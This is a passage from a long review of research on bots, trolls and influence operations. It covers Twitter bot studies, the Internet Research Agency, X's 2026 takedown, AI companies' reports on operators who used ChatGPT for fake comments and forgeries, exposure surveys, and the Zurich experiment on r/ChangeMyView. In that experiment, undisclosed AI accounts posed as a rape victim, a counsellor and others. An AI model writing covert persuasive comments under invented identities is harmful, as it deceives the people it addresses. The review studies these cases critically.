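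All three main results could be true at once. A group of bots could send many links to unreliable sites, speed up the spread of true and false claims equally and receive few retweets per account. Cresci and colleagues, two of whom co-wrote the 2018 bot study, complain that differences in definitions, detectors and datasets have produced "seemingly irreconcilable findings". Those differences explain much of the apparent conflict here, but it remains unclear how many of the accounts labelled as bots were automated.

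### Who the superspreaders were

Researchers who started with the heaviest sharers, without assuming they were bots, found a more varied group. DeVerna and colleagues report that Grinberg and colleagues, in a 2019 study of fake news during the 2016 election, found that 0.1% of users sent about 80% of the misinformation. Grinberg and colleagues suspected that these users were cyborgs.

Baribi-Bartov and colleagues looked for bots among the accounts of the 2,107 voters who shared most of the fake news in their 2020 panel. Using Botometer and manual checks, they estimated that at most 7.1% of these accounts were bots (95% confidence interval 2.0–12.2%). The proportion was not significantly different among the heaviest sharers of other political news. The accounts' posting times and the apps they used also showed no sign of unusual automation.

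Heavy retweeting is a simpler explanation than automation for how much supersharers posted. Retweets made up 75% of the average supersharer's tweets, compared with 33% for the panel as a whole. The average supersharer posted about 16 political links a day, fewer than three of them to fake news sites. A determined person could post that many by hand.

They were 58 years old on average, and 59% were women. Registered Republicans made up 64% of the group, and a disproportionate share lived in Florida, Arizona and Texas. About 5% of the voters on the panel followed at least one of them. For an average follower, they supplied almost a quarter of the fake news available from the accounts that person followed.

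This study cannot show how much of the fake news on Twitter as a whole came from bots. Baribi-Bartov, Swire-Thompson and Grinberg (2024) built the panel by matching voter records to Twitter accounts by full name and location, as they explain in *Supplementary Materials for Supersharers of fake news on Twitter*. Bots and trolls with invented names would rarely match a real voter, so this method excludes most of them, which partly explains the low share of bots in the panel.

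The study shows that some real people share fake news on a scale that looks suspicious. Heavy sharing alone is therefore no longer a good reason to suspect that an account is automated, which makes the figure of 33% of superspreaders labelled as bots in 2016 less convincing. The figure could still be right, because the 2016 group was more extreme and Twitter may have removed many bots between the two elections.

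DeVerna and colleagues studied accounts whose posts other people spread. They took a 10% sample of public tweets from January to October 2020 and found 2.4 million that linked to low-credibility sites. In the first two months, 47,012 users wrote at least one of these tweets. The researchers ranked these users by followers, bot score, retweets received and an "h-index" borrowed from the measurement of academic careers. A user has an h-index of at least 100 if 100 of their posts with low-credibility links got at least 100 retweets each, so a single viral post is not enough for a high score.

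The researchers then checked which ranking best identified future superspreaders, the users whose low-credibility posts would get the most retweets over the next eight months. Ranking users by past retweets or by h-index came close to the best possible ranking, and worked better than ranking them by bot score or number of followers.

When DeVerna and colleagues classified the top accounts by hand, 52% were political, including activists, pundits and anonymous partisan accounts. Others belonged to low-credibility media outlets and people connected with them, or to small influencers with around 14,000 followers. The top accounts used more toxic language than typical sharers of low-credibility content. The researchers found signs that Twitter was overlooking superspreaders who were verified and had very large followings.

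These results conflict less directly with the earlier finding about bots than they seem to, because the two studies define "superspreader" differently. Shao and colleagues chose the accounts that posted the most links, including retweets. DeVerna and colleagues credited each retweet to the author of the original post, so a bot that only retweets could never appear among their superspreaders. A pundit who writes a popular post and a bot that retweets it both help spread it, but the first method would identify only the bot and the second only the pundit.

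### The recommendation algorithm as a rival explanation

Counts of tweets and retweets also leave out how Twitter itself affected what people saw. In comments collected by Science Media Center Germany, Lisa-Maria Neudert of the Oxford Internet Institute noted that researchers received unfiltered tweets through Twitter's API. But Twitter limited the visibility of some tweets, so a link that bots had shared thousands of times may have appeared in few people's feeds. A post could also spread widely without any help from bots if Twitter's software predicted that many people would react to it and showed it to them.

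According to Li and Gao's review of earlier work, outside audits by Corsi (2024) and by Ye and colleagues (2025) found signs that low-credibility and political content was amplified on X. Another audit, by Milli and colleagues (2025), found that X's timeline amplified divisive content that users said they did not want.

Li and Gao looked for the cause inside the algorithm, using the code that X published in 2023. The ranking program combines the predicted probabilities of different reactions to a post into a score:

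score = 13.5 × P(reply) + 1 × P(retweet) + 0.5 × P(like) + …

Posts with higher scores appear higher in the feed. Because the formula adds the expected reactions, many likes and retweets can make up for a lack of replies. Suppose 2% of users would reply to one post, 3% would retweet it and 10% would like it. Its score is 0.27 + 0.03 + 0.05 = 0.35. A second post with 1% replies, 10% retweets and 23% likes also scores 0.35, although it would get half as many replies.

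Li and Gao argue that this favours unreliable content, because people can like or retweet a post without thinking about it, while replying takes more effort. In tweets about the 2024 US election, replies made up 33% of the reactions to an average low-credibility tweet and 46% of the reactions to a high-credibility tweet with the same total number of reactions.

They tested the idea by building a simulation of the ranking system and adjusting it to reproduce patterns in the election data. Changing the weights did little to reduce the exposure of low-credibility tweets relative to high-credibility ones, and sometimes increased it. A rule that held posts back until their predicted replies and quotes were high enough reduced this relative exposure significantly, without lowering total engagement. The result held in 46 variations of the test.

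*Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* claims that the algorithm gives low-credibility tweets more exposure than they would get under a different rule. In its data, these tweets still appeared far less often on average than high-credibility ones, many of which came from or linked to large news organisations. This is consistent with the claim, because a feed can increase a fringe site's exposure and still show its posts to far fewer people than those of a major newspaper.

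The argument also assumes that replies are a sign of thought. Some replies are insults, though, so a rule that rewards replies could promote posts that make people angry. The simulation did not let users or posters adapt to the new rule, so it cannot show whether people who spread unreliable content would learn to provoke more replies.

The algorithm is a plausible but untested explanation for the events of 2016. Li and Gao reconstructed the system X published in 2023, and Twitter may have ranked tweets differently in 2016. X has also changed the system since 2023. The version it published in January 2026 still adds the predicted reactions together, but the weights it released in August reduced the value of a reply from 13.5 to 5.

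Bots could also influence which posts Twitter's ranking algorithm shows people. The algorithm uses a post's author and past engagement to predict how people will react, so likes and retweets from bots might cause it to show the post to more people. This could make bots matter even if nobody read the tweets they wrote. Testing this would require records of which posts appeared in which feeds and reliable information about which accounts were automated, and none of these studies had both.

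## Studies of accounts exposed as fake

Researchers do not need a bot score to identify fake accounts that a platform, a government or an outside investigator has already traced to an influence operation. This tracing, called attribution, relies on other evidence, and the resulting lists can include trolls, whom an automation detector would miss.

### How investigators attribute accounts

Platforms hold most of the evidence used to identify fake accounts and their operators. DiResta (2026), in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research is Good Again*, lists internet addresses, login patterns, device information and connections among accounts, none of which outsiders can see. DiResta formerly studied influence operations at the Stanford Internet Observatory, which published more than 70 analyses of them between 2019 and 2024. Twitter's evidence might show that a network operated from China, but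 not always who ran it or whether the Chinese government had ordered it. Outside researchers could follow a network across several platforms, and their findings did not always support the platform's description.

AI companies can also see what operators ask their models to do. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes a group of ChatGPT users who wrote their prompts in Chinese, hid their location and asked for comments that sounded like ordinary Americans. They also had ChatGPT polish their work reports. OpenAI concluded that they were probably a social media team at a private Chinese company with provincial governments as clients.

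These studies cover only operations that somebody caught and chose to disclose. OpenAI, for example, has no logs from an operator who runs an open model on his own computers. Undetected operations may have been better run, in which case studies of exposed accounts underestimate how effective such operations are. Early suspension also limits an account's audience, so a small audience may partly reflect how quickly the platform acted.

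Disclosure can bias the sample in the other direction, because companies such as X and Meta decide which removals to announce and have reason to choose the striking ones. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes its cases as the most notable and novel the company found.

Outsiders usually can't check the lists for mistakes either. Twitter did not publish the criteria behind its list of accounts run by the Internet Research Agency, which became the main case in this research.

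### The Internet Research Agency

A US indictment of February 2018 alleged that the agency employed hundreds of people, with separate departments for graphics, data analysis and search-engine optimisation. By July 2016 more than 80 employees were working on the project aimed at Americans, in day and night shifts to match US time zones.

In late 2017 the US Congress released the names of about 2,700 accounts that Twitter had suspended for links to the agency. Zannettou, Caulfield and colleagues (2018), in *Disinformation Warfare*, searched for these accounts in a 1% sample of public tweets. They found 27,000 tweets that about 1,000 of the accounts had posted between January 2016 and September 2017, and compared them with tweets by 1,000 random users who posted at similar rates. The list was incomplete, because six days before they wrote up the work, Twitter announced that it had found more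 than 1,000 other troll accounts.

Darren Linvill and Patrick Warren of Clemson University sorted the agency's English-language accounts into five types in *Troll Factories* (2020). Right trolls posed as populist conservatives, left trolls as activists concerned mainly with race and identity, and news feeds as local news services. Hashtag gamers joined in word games built around a hashtag. Fearmongers, the only type that specialised in made-up news, spread alarm about invented crises, such as an outbreak of food poisoning from turkeys.

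Operators could also change an account's type. Zannettou and colleagues traced one whose description in May 2016 was "National American news". That September it became "Blacks4DTrump", a supposed group of African-American Trump supporters. Over the next eleven months it grew from 1,200 followers to nearly 9,000. Its operators then deleted almost all its tweets and changed the profile to that of a proud Texan who wanted to stop Islam. The account kept the followers it had gained under its earlier identities.

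### What the agency's accounts linked to

A study that looked only for links to low-credibility sites would have missed much of what the agency did. Just over half of the trolls' tweets contained a link, and 13% of the links led to other pages on Twitter. Nearly 5% led to five American news organisations, including local broadcasters in Kansas and San Francisco, that were among the 20 most common destinations. This fits the news feeds that Linvill and Warren describe, which built a local audience by sharing real stories from regional media.

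Russian news sites received about twice as many links as those five American ones. The most popular was the Federal News Agency, which US prosecutors later tied to the same funding as the Internet Research Agency. RT, the Russian state broadcaster, received less than 1%. Many of these links were probably meant for Russians, since 27% of the trolls' tweets were in Russian.

The share that went to low-credibility sites is harder to establish. The 20 most common destinations account for only 44% of the links, and the largest apart from Twitter was an obscure site called reportsecret.com, with 7%. Zannettou and colleagues classified links by type for their analysis of influence, and 211 of the 989 different links led to news sites on their list. But they put mainstream and "alternative" outlets in one category, so their figures do not show how many of those links led to low-credibility sites.

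### Where automation came in

The agency paid people to post, but it used software too. Every tweet carries the name of the program that sent it, and Zannettou and colleagues list the ten most common programs for each group. Grouping these by type shows how differently the trolls worked:

| Sent with | Trolls' tweets | Random users' tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter's website | 50% | 6% |
| Services that can post automatically, such as twitterfeed and IFTTT | 39% | 2% |
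| TweetDeck, a dashboard for managing accounts | 8% | 33% |
| Phones and tablets | 1% | 51% |

Half of the tweets came from Twitter's website, as one would expect of employees working at desks. Nearly two fifths came through services that can tweet automatically, for example by posting each new headline from a news site.

About two thirds of the accounts used only one program in the sample. This suggests that the agency automated some accounts, most likely the news feeds, and ran others by hand, with relatively few cyborgs. But the sample contains only about 27 tweets per account, so it may have missed some of the programs they used.

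Twitter also announced in early 2018 that it had found more than 50,000 automated accounts, besides the additional trolls. Zannettou and colleagues suggest that the automated accounts might have been better at driving traffic to particular links, but their data do not cover these accounts.

### How far the trolls' links spread

To measure the trolls' influence, Zannettou and colleagues asked how often a link posted by a troll led other people to post it. They considered four groups: the trolls, other Twitter users, users of the discussion site Reddit, and users of /pol/, the politics board of the anonymous forum 4chan. For each link they fitted a Hawkes process, a statistical model in which every event temporarily raises the chance of further events. The rate at which group B posts a link at time t is

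rate_B(t) = background_B + Σ W(A→B) × g(t − t_i)

The background rate covers posts that none of the four groups prompted, such as one by somebody who found the article on the news site itself. The sum runs over all earlier posts of the link, where A is the group that made the post and t_i is the time of the post. The function g describes how the effect fades with time. The weight W(A→B) is the number of further posts in group B that one post in group A is expected to cause. If the weight from trolls to Twitter users is 0.1, ten posts by trolls lead on average to one more tweet.

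By this measure, the trolls caused 0.01% of other users' tweets of the links they had shared, 0.62% of the posts on Reddit and 0.93% of those on /pol/. Allowing for rounding, the Twitter figure is between 80 and 230 tweets out of 1.5 million, fewer than the 1,461 in which the trolls posted the links themselves.

The 1% sample probably makes these estimates too low. If a troll's tweet prompted ten retweets, the sample would usually contain none of the eleven. If it included one of the retweets but not the original, the model would not attribute that retweet to the trolls' influence. Trolls whom Twitter had not yet discovered also count as ordinary users. And because the model estimates influence from timing, two groups' reactions to the same event can look like one group's influence on the other.

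Zannettou and colleagues describe RT as the exception, calling the trolls "quite effective" at pushing its articles. On Twitter, the trolls' estimated share of posts was about four times as high for RT links as for links to other news, and on Reddit it was five times as high. But the data contain only 19 RT links, which other Twitter users posted 118 times. The trolls' share for other news on Twitter was 0.61%, and four times that share of 118 tweets is about three tweets. The difference between RT and other news was statistically significant, but three tweets in a 1% sample are weak evidence that the trolls were "quite effective".

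The model also covers only links, not the slogans, pictures and arguments that may have mattered more to the agency than traffic to websites. It does not measure effects on voters. Zannettou and colleagues think it likely that the trolls were not very good at spreading news and cared more about stirring up disputes.

### X's 200,000 accounts

On 27 August 2026 X said it had found a bot farm of about 200,000 fake accounts, which it suspected of running influence campaigns from China. According to DiResta, this was X's first public takedown in years. About 200 of the accounts, or one in a thousand, had posted about American AI and energy policy. They complained that data centres strained the electricity grid and raised household bills.

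X said only that these posts "could manipulate a legitimate debate", but Axios' *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (2026) claimed in its headline that they had. The article itself is more careful and describes the opposition to data centres as very real. In an August survey by the University of Pennsylvania, 61% of Americans opposed new data centres in their area, 12 points more than in the spring.

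In *X said Chinese bots fuelled the data centre backlash. A researcher checked*, Stan (2026) describes how Linvill looked for posts from the accounts, which X had not named. X's published screenshots showed an unusual hashtag, #capacityauction, so Linvill searched for it on a Clemson platform that keeps data from suspended X accounts. The search returned 90 posts, all from January. Each account had posted two or three times before X suspended it, and at least 59 had received no likes, replies or other reactions.

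Linvill concluded that "no real humans saw these posts about data centers". This goes slightly beyond the evidence, because a post that nobody likes may still appear in a few people's feeds. The 59 accounts are also fewer than a third of the 200 that X counted, and the search would have missed any post without the hashtag. Still, ninety posts over a few days in January are a very poor explanation for a 12-point shift in national opinion.

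OpenAI found what looks like the same campaign two months before X's announcement. The Chinese team whose prompts it read used ChatGPT to write comments and draw comic strips about electricity prices, which then appeared on X with the hashtag #capacityauction. OpenAI found no evidence that the campaign had spread meaningfully beyond its own activity. This finding usefully supports Linvill's because OpenAI needs data centres and had little reason to play down a foreign campaign against them.

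The covert posts in this campaign linked to legitimate news, so no list of low-credibility sites would have flagged them. Several linked to local coverage of an auction in which a regional grid operator had bought generating capacity at the maximum permitted price. The campaign misrepresented who was posting, as the Internet Research Agency had done with its local news feeds.

### What AI companies have found

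OpenAI published its first report on influence operations in May 2024. According to Michigan Public (2024), operators in Russia, China, Iran and Israel had used the company's tools to write comments, invent names for fake accounts and fix computer code. By October 2026 OpenAI had exposed 30 covert operations. It rates them on the Breakout Scale, which measures how far an operation's material spreads. The lowest rating, 1, is for posts that stay on one platform and do not spread beyond the operation's own accounts. Higher ratings require that established media, and then prominent people, pick up the material, and a 6 requires a policy response or a call for violence.

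OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, describes one Russian and one Iranian operation. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) gives the ratings. The table also includes a second Chinese campaign from the June report, one that attacked American tariffs and technology policy.

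| Activity | Main channel | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Russian operation in Latin America | Front organisation and forged documents | 5 |
| Iranian articles | Seven invented journalists | 4 |
| Iranian comments | Social media | 2 |
| Chinese campaign on tariffs and technology | Fake accounts on X | 1 |

The Russian operation ran a supposed research centre in Latin America. Its local employees apparently did honest research without knowing whom they worked for. The operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors, and only sometimes to produce forgeries. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that some of the operators' false claims spread widely enough to prompt fact-checks and official denials.

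The high rating is due to one forgery. The operators said they had emailed schools in Lima, Peru, posing as the regional education authority, and told them to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera. Bandera was a nationalist leader whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), a Peruvian outlet reported that one school held such an event. The story reached the Polish press, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested barring professed supporters of Bandera from entering the country.

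The operators' reports are poor evidence of what they achieved, because they had a strong incentive to impress their superiors. NPR notes that they took credit for some events they had nothing to do with. The press stories and the politician's reaction are public, so the Peruvian case doesn't rest on the operators' word alone. But the scale measures who repeated a story, not how many people saw it, so a remark by one politician can raise an operation to 5 even if few voters heard of it.

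The Iranian operators ran two campaigns at once. They had ChatGPT write batches of social media comments, which drew few likes, views or replies. They also used it to polish long articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran, which they offered to editors under the names of seven invented journalists. About a dozen outlets, one with almost 2 million followers on Facebook, published or republished nearly 100 of these articles. Linvill told NPR that a few years ago an Iranian operation would have struggled much more to write English that legitimate outlets would print.

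OpenAI sees the same pattern across the operations it has exposed. Those that get material into real media tend to reach further than those that rely on fake accounts. OpenAI learns of these operations only because they use ChatGPT, so the pattern may not hold for operations that don't. In its June report, the company noted that China's strategy for such campaigns favours Chinese models run locally.

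### Why account numbers say little about audience

An operation can have many accounts but almost no audience. On 26 October 2022, the day before Elon Musk took over Twitter, the company gave researchers data on six fake networks that had targeted the US midterm elections, three from China and three from Iran. DiResta reports that the networks had produced 705,864 tweets, 84% of which got no likes. The most successful tweet got 31,303 reactions.

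A new account has no followers, so its posts reach almost nobody unless other users share them or the platform's ranking promotes them. An operator can easily open another thousand accounts with software, but each of those also starts with no followers. The accounts can like and follow one another, which makes them look more popular but adds no real readers. The number of accounts in a takedown therefore mostly reflects the operator's effort, or how many accounts the platform managed to find.

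Followers take much longer to collect. Before 2016, the Internet Research Agency had already created 71% of the accounts that Zannettou and colleagues studied, and they had 7,000 followers on average. "Blacks4DTrump", with nearly 9,000 followers, probably had a larger audience than all 59 accounts that Linvill found without engagement put together. A researcher who counted accounts would make those 59 look 59 times as important as "Blacks4DTrump".

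Other operators use an audience that someone else has built, as the Iranians did with their articles. In *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*, Linvill explains to Jackson and Hendrix (2026) that the Russian campaign Storm-1516 plants its invented stories with established influencers. Such a campaign needs few fake accounts, and removing them does little to stop the influencers or the real people who repeat the story.

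Follower counts can also mislead, though less badly. Some followers are fake, others have stopped using the platform, and most will not see any given post. The outlet with almost 2 million Facebook followers may have shown an Iranian article to a few hundred of them or a few hundred thousand.

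## Surveys and experiments on people exposed to fake accounts

To find out who saw a troll's posts and whether anyone changed their mind, researchers need data on what reached particular people's feeds and what those people thought before and after. A follower count provides neither kind of data. *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023) combines both for the 2016 US presidential election.

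### Russian trolls in American feeds

The polling firm YouGov surveyed 1,496 Americans three times between April and late October 2016, and after the election asked them whether and how they had voted. All of them had agreed to share their Twitter account names. Eady and colleagues collected all 1.2 billion posts from the accounts these people followed during the eight months before the election. They then searched the posts for tweets by accounts that Twitter had linked to foreign influence campaigns.

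About 63% of the respondents had at least one post by the Internet Research Agency in their feeds. That share of all American Twitter users would be roughly 32 million people. Facebook's figure for its own platform was 126 million over two years. The posts usually reached respondents through retweets by ordinary accounts they followed, and most respondents had not chosen to follow a troll themselves.

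The 32 million is a poor guide to how much people saw, because 1% of respondents received 70% of the exposures and 10% received 98%. In the last month of the campaign the average was about four Russian posts a day. If exposure was as concentrated in that month as over the whole period, the average breaks down like this:

| Respondents | Share of Russian posts | Posts per person per day |
|---|---|---|
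| Most exposed 1% (15 people) | 70% | About 280 |
| Next 9% (135 people) | 28% | About 12 |
| Other 90% (1,346 people) | 2% | One every 11 days |

Over the same month, the average respondent's feed contained 106 posts a day from national news media and 35 from politicians. Strong Republicans had about nine times as many Russian posts in their feeds as Democrats or independents, so the people most exposed probably already supported Donald Trump.

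To look for effects on opinion, Eady and colleagues used eight campaign issues, such as the proposed wall on the Mexican border. Respondents gave their own position on a scale from 0 to 100 and said where they thought Trump and Hillary Clinton stood. The distance between the two candidates served as a measure of perceived polarisation. In outline, the analysis fits this equation:

change in a person's answer = a + b × log(Russian posts in the feed + 1)

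Comparing each person's answers with their own earlier ones removes the effect of lasting differences between people, such as lifelong party loyalty. With the logarithm, going from 10 posts to 100 counts about as much as going from 100 to 1,000. On the issue questions, a positive b would mean that people with more Russian posts in their feeds had moved further towards Trump's position.

Eady and colleagues repeated the analysis with a yes-or-no measure of exposure. Two of the 36 estimates for issues, ideology and polarisation were statistically significant, about as many as chance alone would produce, and neither indicated greater polarisation. They also found no meaningful relationship with voting. Compared with no exposure, respondents' actual exposure was associated with a Trump vote 0.18 percentage points lower, with a 90% interval from 1.15 points lower to 0.78 points higher.

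### How much the 2016 result rules out

Eady and colleagues compare their estimates for voting with Trump's margin of 0.77 points in Wisconsin, but the comparison needs two adjustments. Each voter who switches from Clinton to Trump changes the margin by two votes, so a net switch of 0.78 points, the top of the interval, would change it by about 1.6 points. But the estimate covers only Twitter users, who were about 21% of American adults, so the change across the electorate would be about 0.33 points. This is less than half of the Wisconsin margin, provided that Twitter users there resembled those elsewhere and voted at the same rate as other adults.

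But the interval allows only for chance. Nobody assigned the Russian posts at random, and people whose feeds contained many of them may have differed from others in ways that also affected how their opinions changed. If they would otherwise have moved towards Clinton, the trolls could have had an effect that the analysis missed. Eady and colleagues say they cannot establish cause.

The evidence on opinions is not very precise. For 17 of 18 outcomes, Eady and colleagues could rule out a relationship larger than 0.2 standard deviations. They also cite a large field experiment in which targeted advertisements on political issues shifted opinions by about 0.01 standard deviations, so their study could have missed an effect several times as large as that of ordinary political advertising. The estimates also depend mostly on a small group of heavily exposed Republicans, which makes them weak evidence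 about other groups, such as left-wing voters whom the trolls might have persuaded not to vote.

Another weakness is that the study measured only potential exposure. The researchers knew which posts the followed accounts had sent, but not which ones a respondent saw or read. Random errors of this kind usually make a relationship look weaker than it is. The first survey also took place in April 2016, so the baseline includes any opinions that the trolls had already changed.

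The study would miss some effects even with perfect records of what people read. If a newspaper quoted a troll as an ordinary voter and all the respondents read the article, those with many troll posts in their feeds and those with none would change their minds equally, so comparing them would show no effect. The study also leaves out other platforms, images and videos, and the hacking of political organisations. Eady and colleagues suggest that the campaign's largest effect may have come from convincing Americans that it had worked, which gave them a reason to distrust the election.

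### First contacts with trolls in 2017

*Assessing the Russian Internet Research Agency’s impact on the political attitudes* (Bail, Guay and colleagues, 2019) also found no substantial effect. The researchers used two surveys, from October and November 2017, of 1,239 Republicans and Democrats who visited Twitter at least three times a week. Twitter gave them the identities of 4,256 accounts run by the agency, so they could check which respondents had interacted with one.

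Bail and colleagues defined interaction broadly, to include liking or retweeting a troll's tweet, following a troll, and following somebody who mentioned one. By this definition, 19% of respondents had interacted with a troll at some point, but most had done so before the first survey or after the second. The study compared the 44 people whose first interaction fell between the surveys with 1,106 who had had none.

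Contact with trolls had no significant effect on any of the six outcomes compared. Two concerned hostility towards the other party (for example, whether respondents would be unhappy if a relative married one of its supporters), and two concerned political views. The last two used data from Twitter itself to measure how many political accounts people followed and how many of those were on their own side.

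With only 44 people in one group, that is not very surprising. In a simple comparison, the smallest effect that researchers have an 80% chance of detecting is roughly

2.8 × √(1/44 + 1/1,106) = 0.43 standard deviations

which would be enormous for a few tweets. Bail and colleagues partly solved this problem by turning to YouGov's records of how liberal or conservative respondents had called themselves between February 2016 and April 2018. This raised the number of people with a first contact to 213 and lowers the detectable effect to about 0.21. They still found nothing, even among the 67 people who had interacted with trolls three or more times. The only measure available for the longer period was a five-point scale of ideology, however, and people may not change their answer on such a scale very easily.

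Bail and colleagues warn that their main analysis can't support conclusions about the 2016 election. Twitter had suspended many of the trolls early in 2017, cutting the number active on a typical day from about 300 to 100. Their sample also left out independents, and they had no data on votes or on whether trolls changed which issues people considered important. They offer a believable reason for the lack of effects. For people who interacted with trolls, those interactions made up an average of 0.1% of their likes, mentions and retweets. The best predictor of contact was following mostly politicians and commentators from one's own side, which suggests that the trolls mainly reached people whose views were already firm.

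*Reduced trolling on Russian holidays and daily US Presidential election odds*, however, cites a working paper in which users changed the frequency and tone of their tweets after the agency's automated accounts contacted them. That result is also a correlation, and the agency may have chosen people who were already becoming more active.

### Attention as a separate outcome

The Clemson researchers Linvill and Warren think opinions and votes may be the wrong things to measure. They and their colleagues studied the Russian campaign Storm-1516 in *Measuring the Impact of State-Sponsored Narrative Laundering*, a 2026 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Narrative laundering means passing an invented story through a series of outlets until its origin is hard to see. In Lawfare, the team that identified Storm-1516 traced one video from a new account on the chat service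 Discord to a fake Telegram channel, then to a Ukrainian separatist politician and then to a Russian state media site.

The paper follows 11 false stories of extravagant spending by Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, and his family. In one, the family had bought a Bugatti sports car. The Paris dealer filed a criminal complaint, and CBS News reported that the invoice offered as proof lacked legally required details and gave the wrong price. Other stories involved yachts and a million dollars' worth of Cartier jewellery.

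These details made the stories easy to measure. Before the campaign, hardly anyone had mentioned Zelenskyy and Cartier together, and nobody could repeat the story without using the word "Cartier". In the transcript that Jackson and Hendrix published, Warren explains that the researchers could measure the stories without downloading millions of posts. They counted the posts on X that mentioned Zelenskyy, and how many of those also contained a word such as "yacht", for several weeks before each story appeared and afterwards. They also tracked the stories in Google searches. On average, about 8% of all posts about Zelenskyy on X in the week after a story's release were about that story.

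That is a large share for an invented purchase, and the near-zero starting point makes the rise hard to attribute to anything else. But the 11 stories were well documented, and stories that nobody repeated are less likely to be documented, so the average for all of Storm-1516's stories is probably lower. The count also measures posts, not views, so it could include posts by the campaign's own influencers that few people saw.

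The subject of a story matters as well. *Paths to Influence* (2023) argues that Russian success in Ukraine was a very hard idea to promote, because the invasion was visibly stalling and a small country resisting a large one made a better story. The 8% may therefore not be typical of influence campaigns in general.

A rise in attention does not imply a rise in belief. Someone who posts that the Bugatti invoice is a forgery adds to the 8%, while someone who believes the story but doesn't post about it adds nothing. The surveys of American voters could not detect a campaign that changed what people argued about but not their opinions, so the Clemson result doesn't contradict the earlier ones.

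Linvill argues that changing what people talk about can be as powerful as changing their minds, because policymakers may take the topics people discuss as a sign of what they believe. This is plausible, but counting posts cannot test it. Experiments give some support for a different way that attention could affect opinion. *Responses to digital disinformation as part of hybrid threats*, a systematic review, describes Thorson's experiments on "belief echoes", in which a false claim continued to affect people's attitudes after they had accepted that it was false. If the Zelenskyy stories work this way, even posts debunking them could do him some harm.

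Because Storm-1516 relies on influencers with real audiences, its success is also weak evidence about what bots can do.

### Spotting bots and trusting their likes

Bots and trolls presumably have less influence on people who recognize them. Elmas cites Radivojevic, Clark and Brenner (2024) as evidence that people are poor at identifying automated accounts. The artificial social network experiment described earlier is consistent with this, since its participants missed nearly half of the bots.

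People's judgement looks slightly better in the records of Botometer's website. Elmas found names ending in a long string of digits, a popular stereotype of bots, on 9.6% of the accounts that people looked up and 8.8% of tweeting accounts in general, so the stereotype seems to have had little influence on which accounts they checked. People were more likely to look up accounts that had recently been active. This suggests that they were reacting to what an account did, which is a more sensible basis for suspicion than its name. But the records cannot show how many bots people fail to notice, because a bot that fooled everybody would never appear in them.

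A bot can also affect people who never read its posts. In *Full Spectrum Propaganda Explained*, from Georgetown's McCourt School, DiResta says that fake likes and shares make users think a position has more support than it does. This is an expert's account of how amplification works, not an experimental result, and it leaves open whether people who overestimate a post's support are more likely to believe or share it.

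An experiment could show randomly chosen people the same post with different numbers of likes and compare their reactions. That would isolate the psychological effect, but it would miss any effect of the fake likes on the platform's ranking. A full test would have to add fake likes to real posts on a real platform, which means deceiving users who have not agreed to take part.

### The Reddit experiment

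Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran AI-powered accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a section of Reddit where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Posters award a "delta" to replies that persuade them to reconsider. The researchers deceived users by not disclosing that language models wrote the accounts' comments.

According to the researchers' summary, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), a program selected posts that did not require recent knowledge and assigned each at random to one of three kinds of AI commenter. Language models drafted 16 replies, another model picked the best in a knockout tournament, and an account posted it, usually about 15 minutes after the original post. A researcher reviewed every comment, so under some definitions these accounts were cyborgs rather than bots.

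| Who wrote the comments | Comments that earned a delta | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI that saw only the post | 17% | 12–23% |
| AI that was also told the poster's likely age, sex, politics and so on | 18% | 13–25% |
| AI trained on comments that had earned deltas | 9% | 5–14% |
| Human users | 3% | 2–3% |

The three kinds of AI were compared in a randomised experiment, and personal information made almost no difference. The comparison with humans is weaker, because people chose which posts to reply to and, unlike the AI, didn't have their replies selected from 16 drafts. The human figure also includes careless replies. Experienced users are a fairer comparison, and the AI with personal information did better than 98% of those who had earned at least 30 deltas.

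The researchers also excluded posts that later disappeared, which left 478 of the 1,061 they had commented on. If none of the excluded posts had led to a delta, the overall success rate would have been about 7%, assuming the three groups were equally large. That is still more than twice the human rate, so missing posts alone probably don't explain the difference.

Some of the comments' success may have come from lying. According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the moderators said that the accounts had posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, analysed the 1,532 comments that Reddit allowed the moderators to release and found that the accounts claimed a personal, professional or social identity in 43%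 of them. (The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* gives a total of 1,783 comments.) The released comments do not show which kind of AI wrote each one, so Jaidka and Ahmed could not compare the three groups.

The researchers say that no user ever raised concerns that AI had written the comments. This is decent evidence that the accounts blended in, though some users may have had unspoken doubts. A delta is also an imperfect measure of persuasion, since nobody checked whether the posters still held their new views a week later.

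Even if the AI was several times as persuasive as people, this would be compatible with the lack of effects from Russian trolls. Users of r/ChangeMyView ask for counterarguments and get a reply of about 200 words written for them, whereas most Americans who encountered the trolls in 2016 had a few of their tweets in their feeds among thousands of others. The Reddit comments also argued about opinions in general, so we can't conclude from their success that similar accounts could get people to believe or share unreliable news.

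The moderators made the experiment public in April 2025, and the university gave the principal investigator a formal warning. Reddit banned the accounts, and 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that the company was preparing legal demands. The researchers apologised, decided not to publish and, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*, permanently stopped using the data. The success rates therefore come only from the researchers' short summary, and others cannot recalculate them from the released comments.

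## Simulations and account removals

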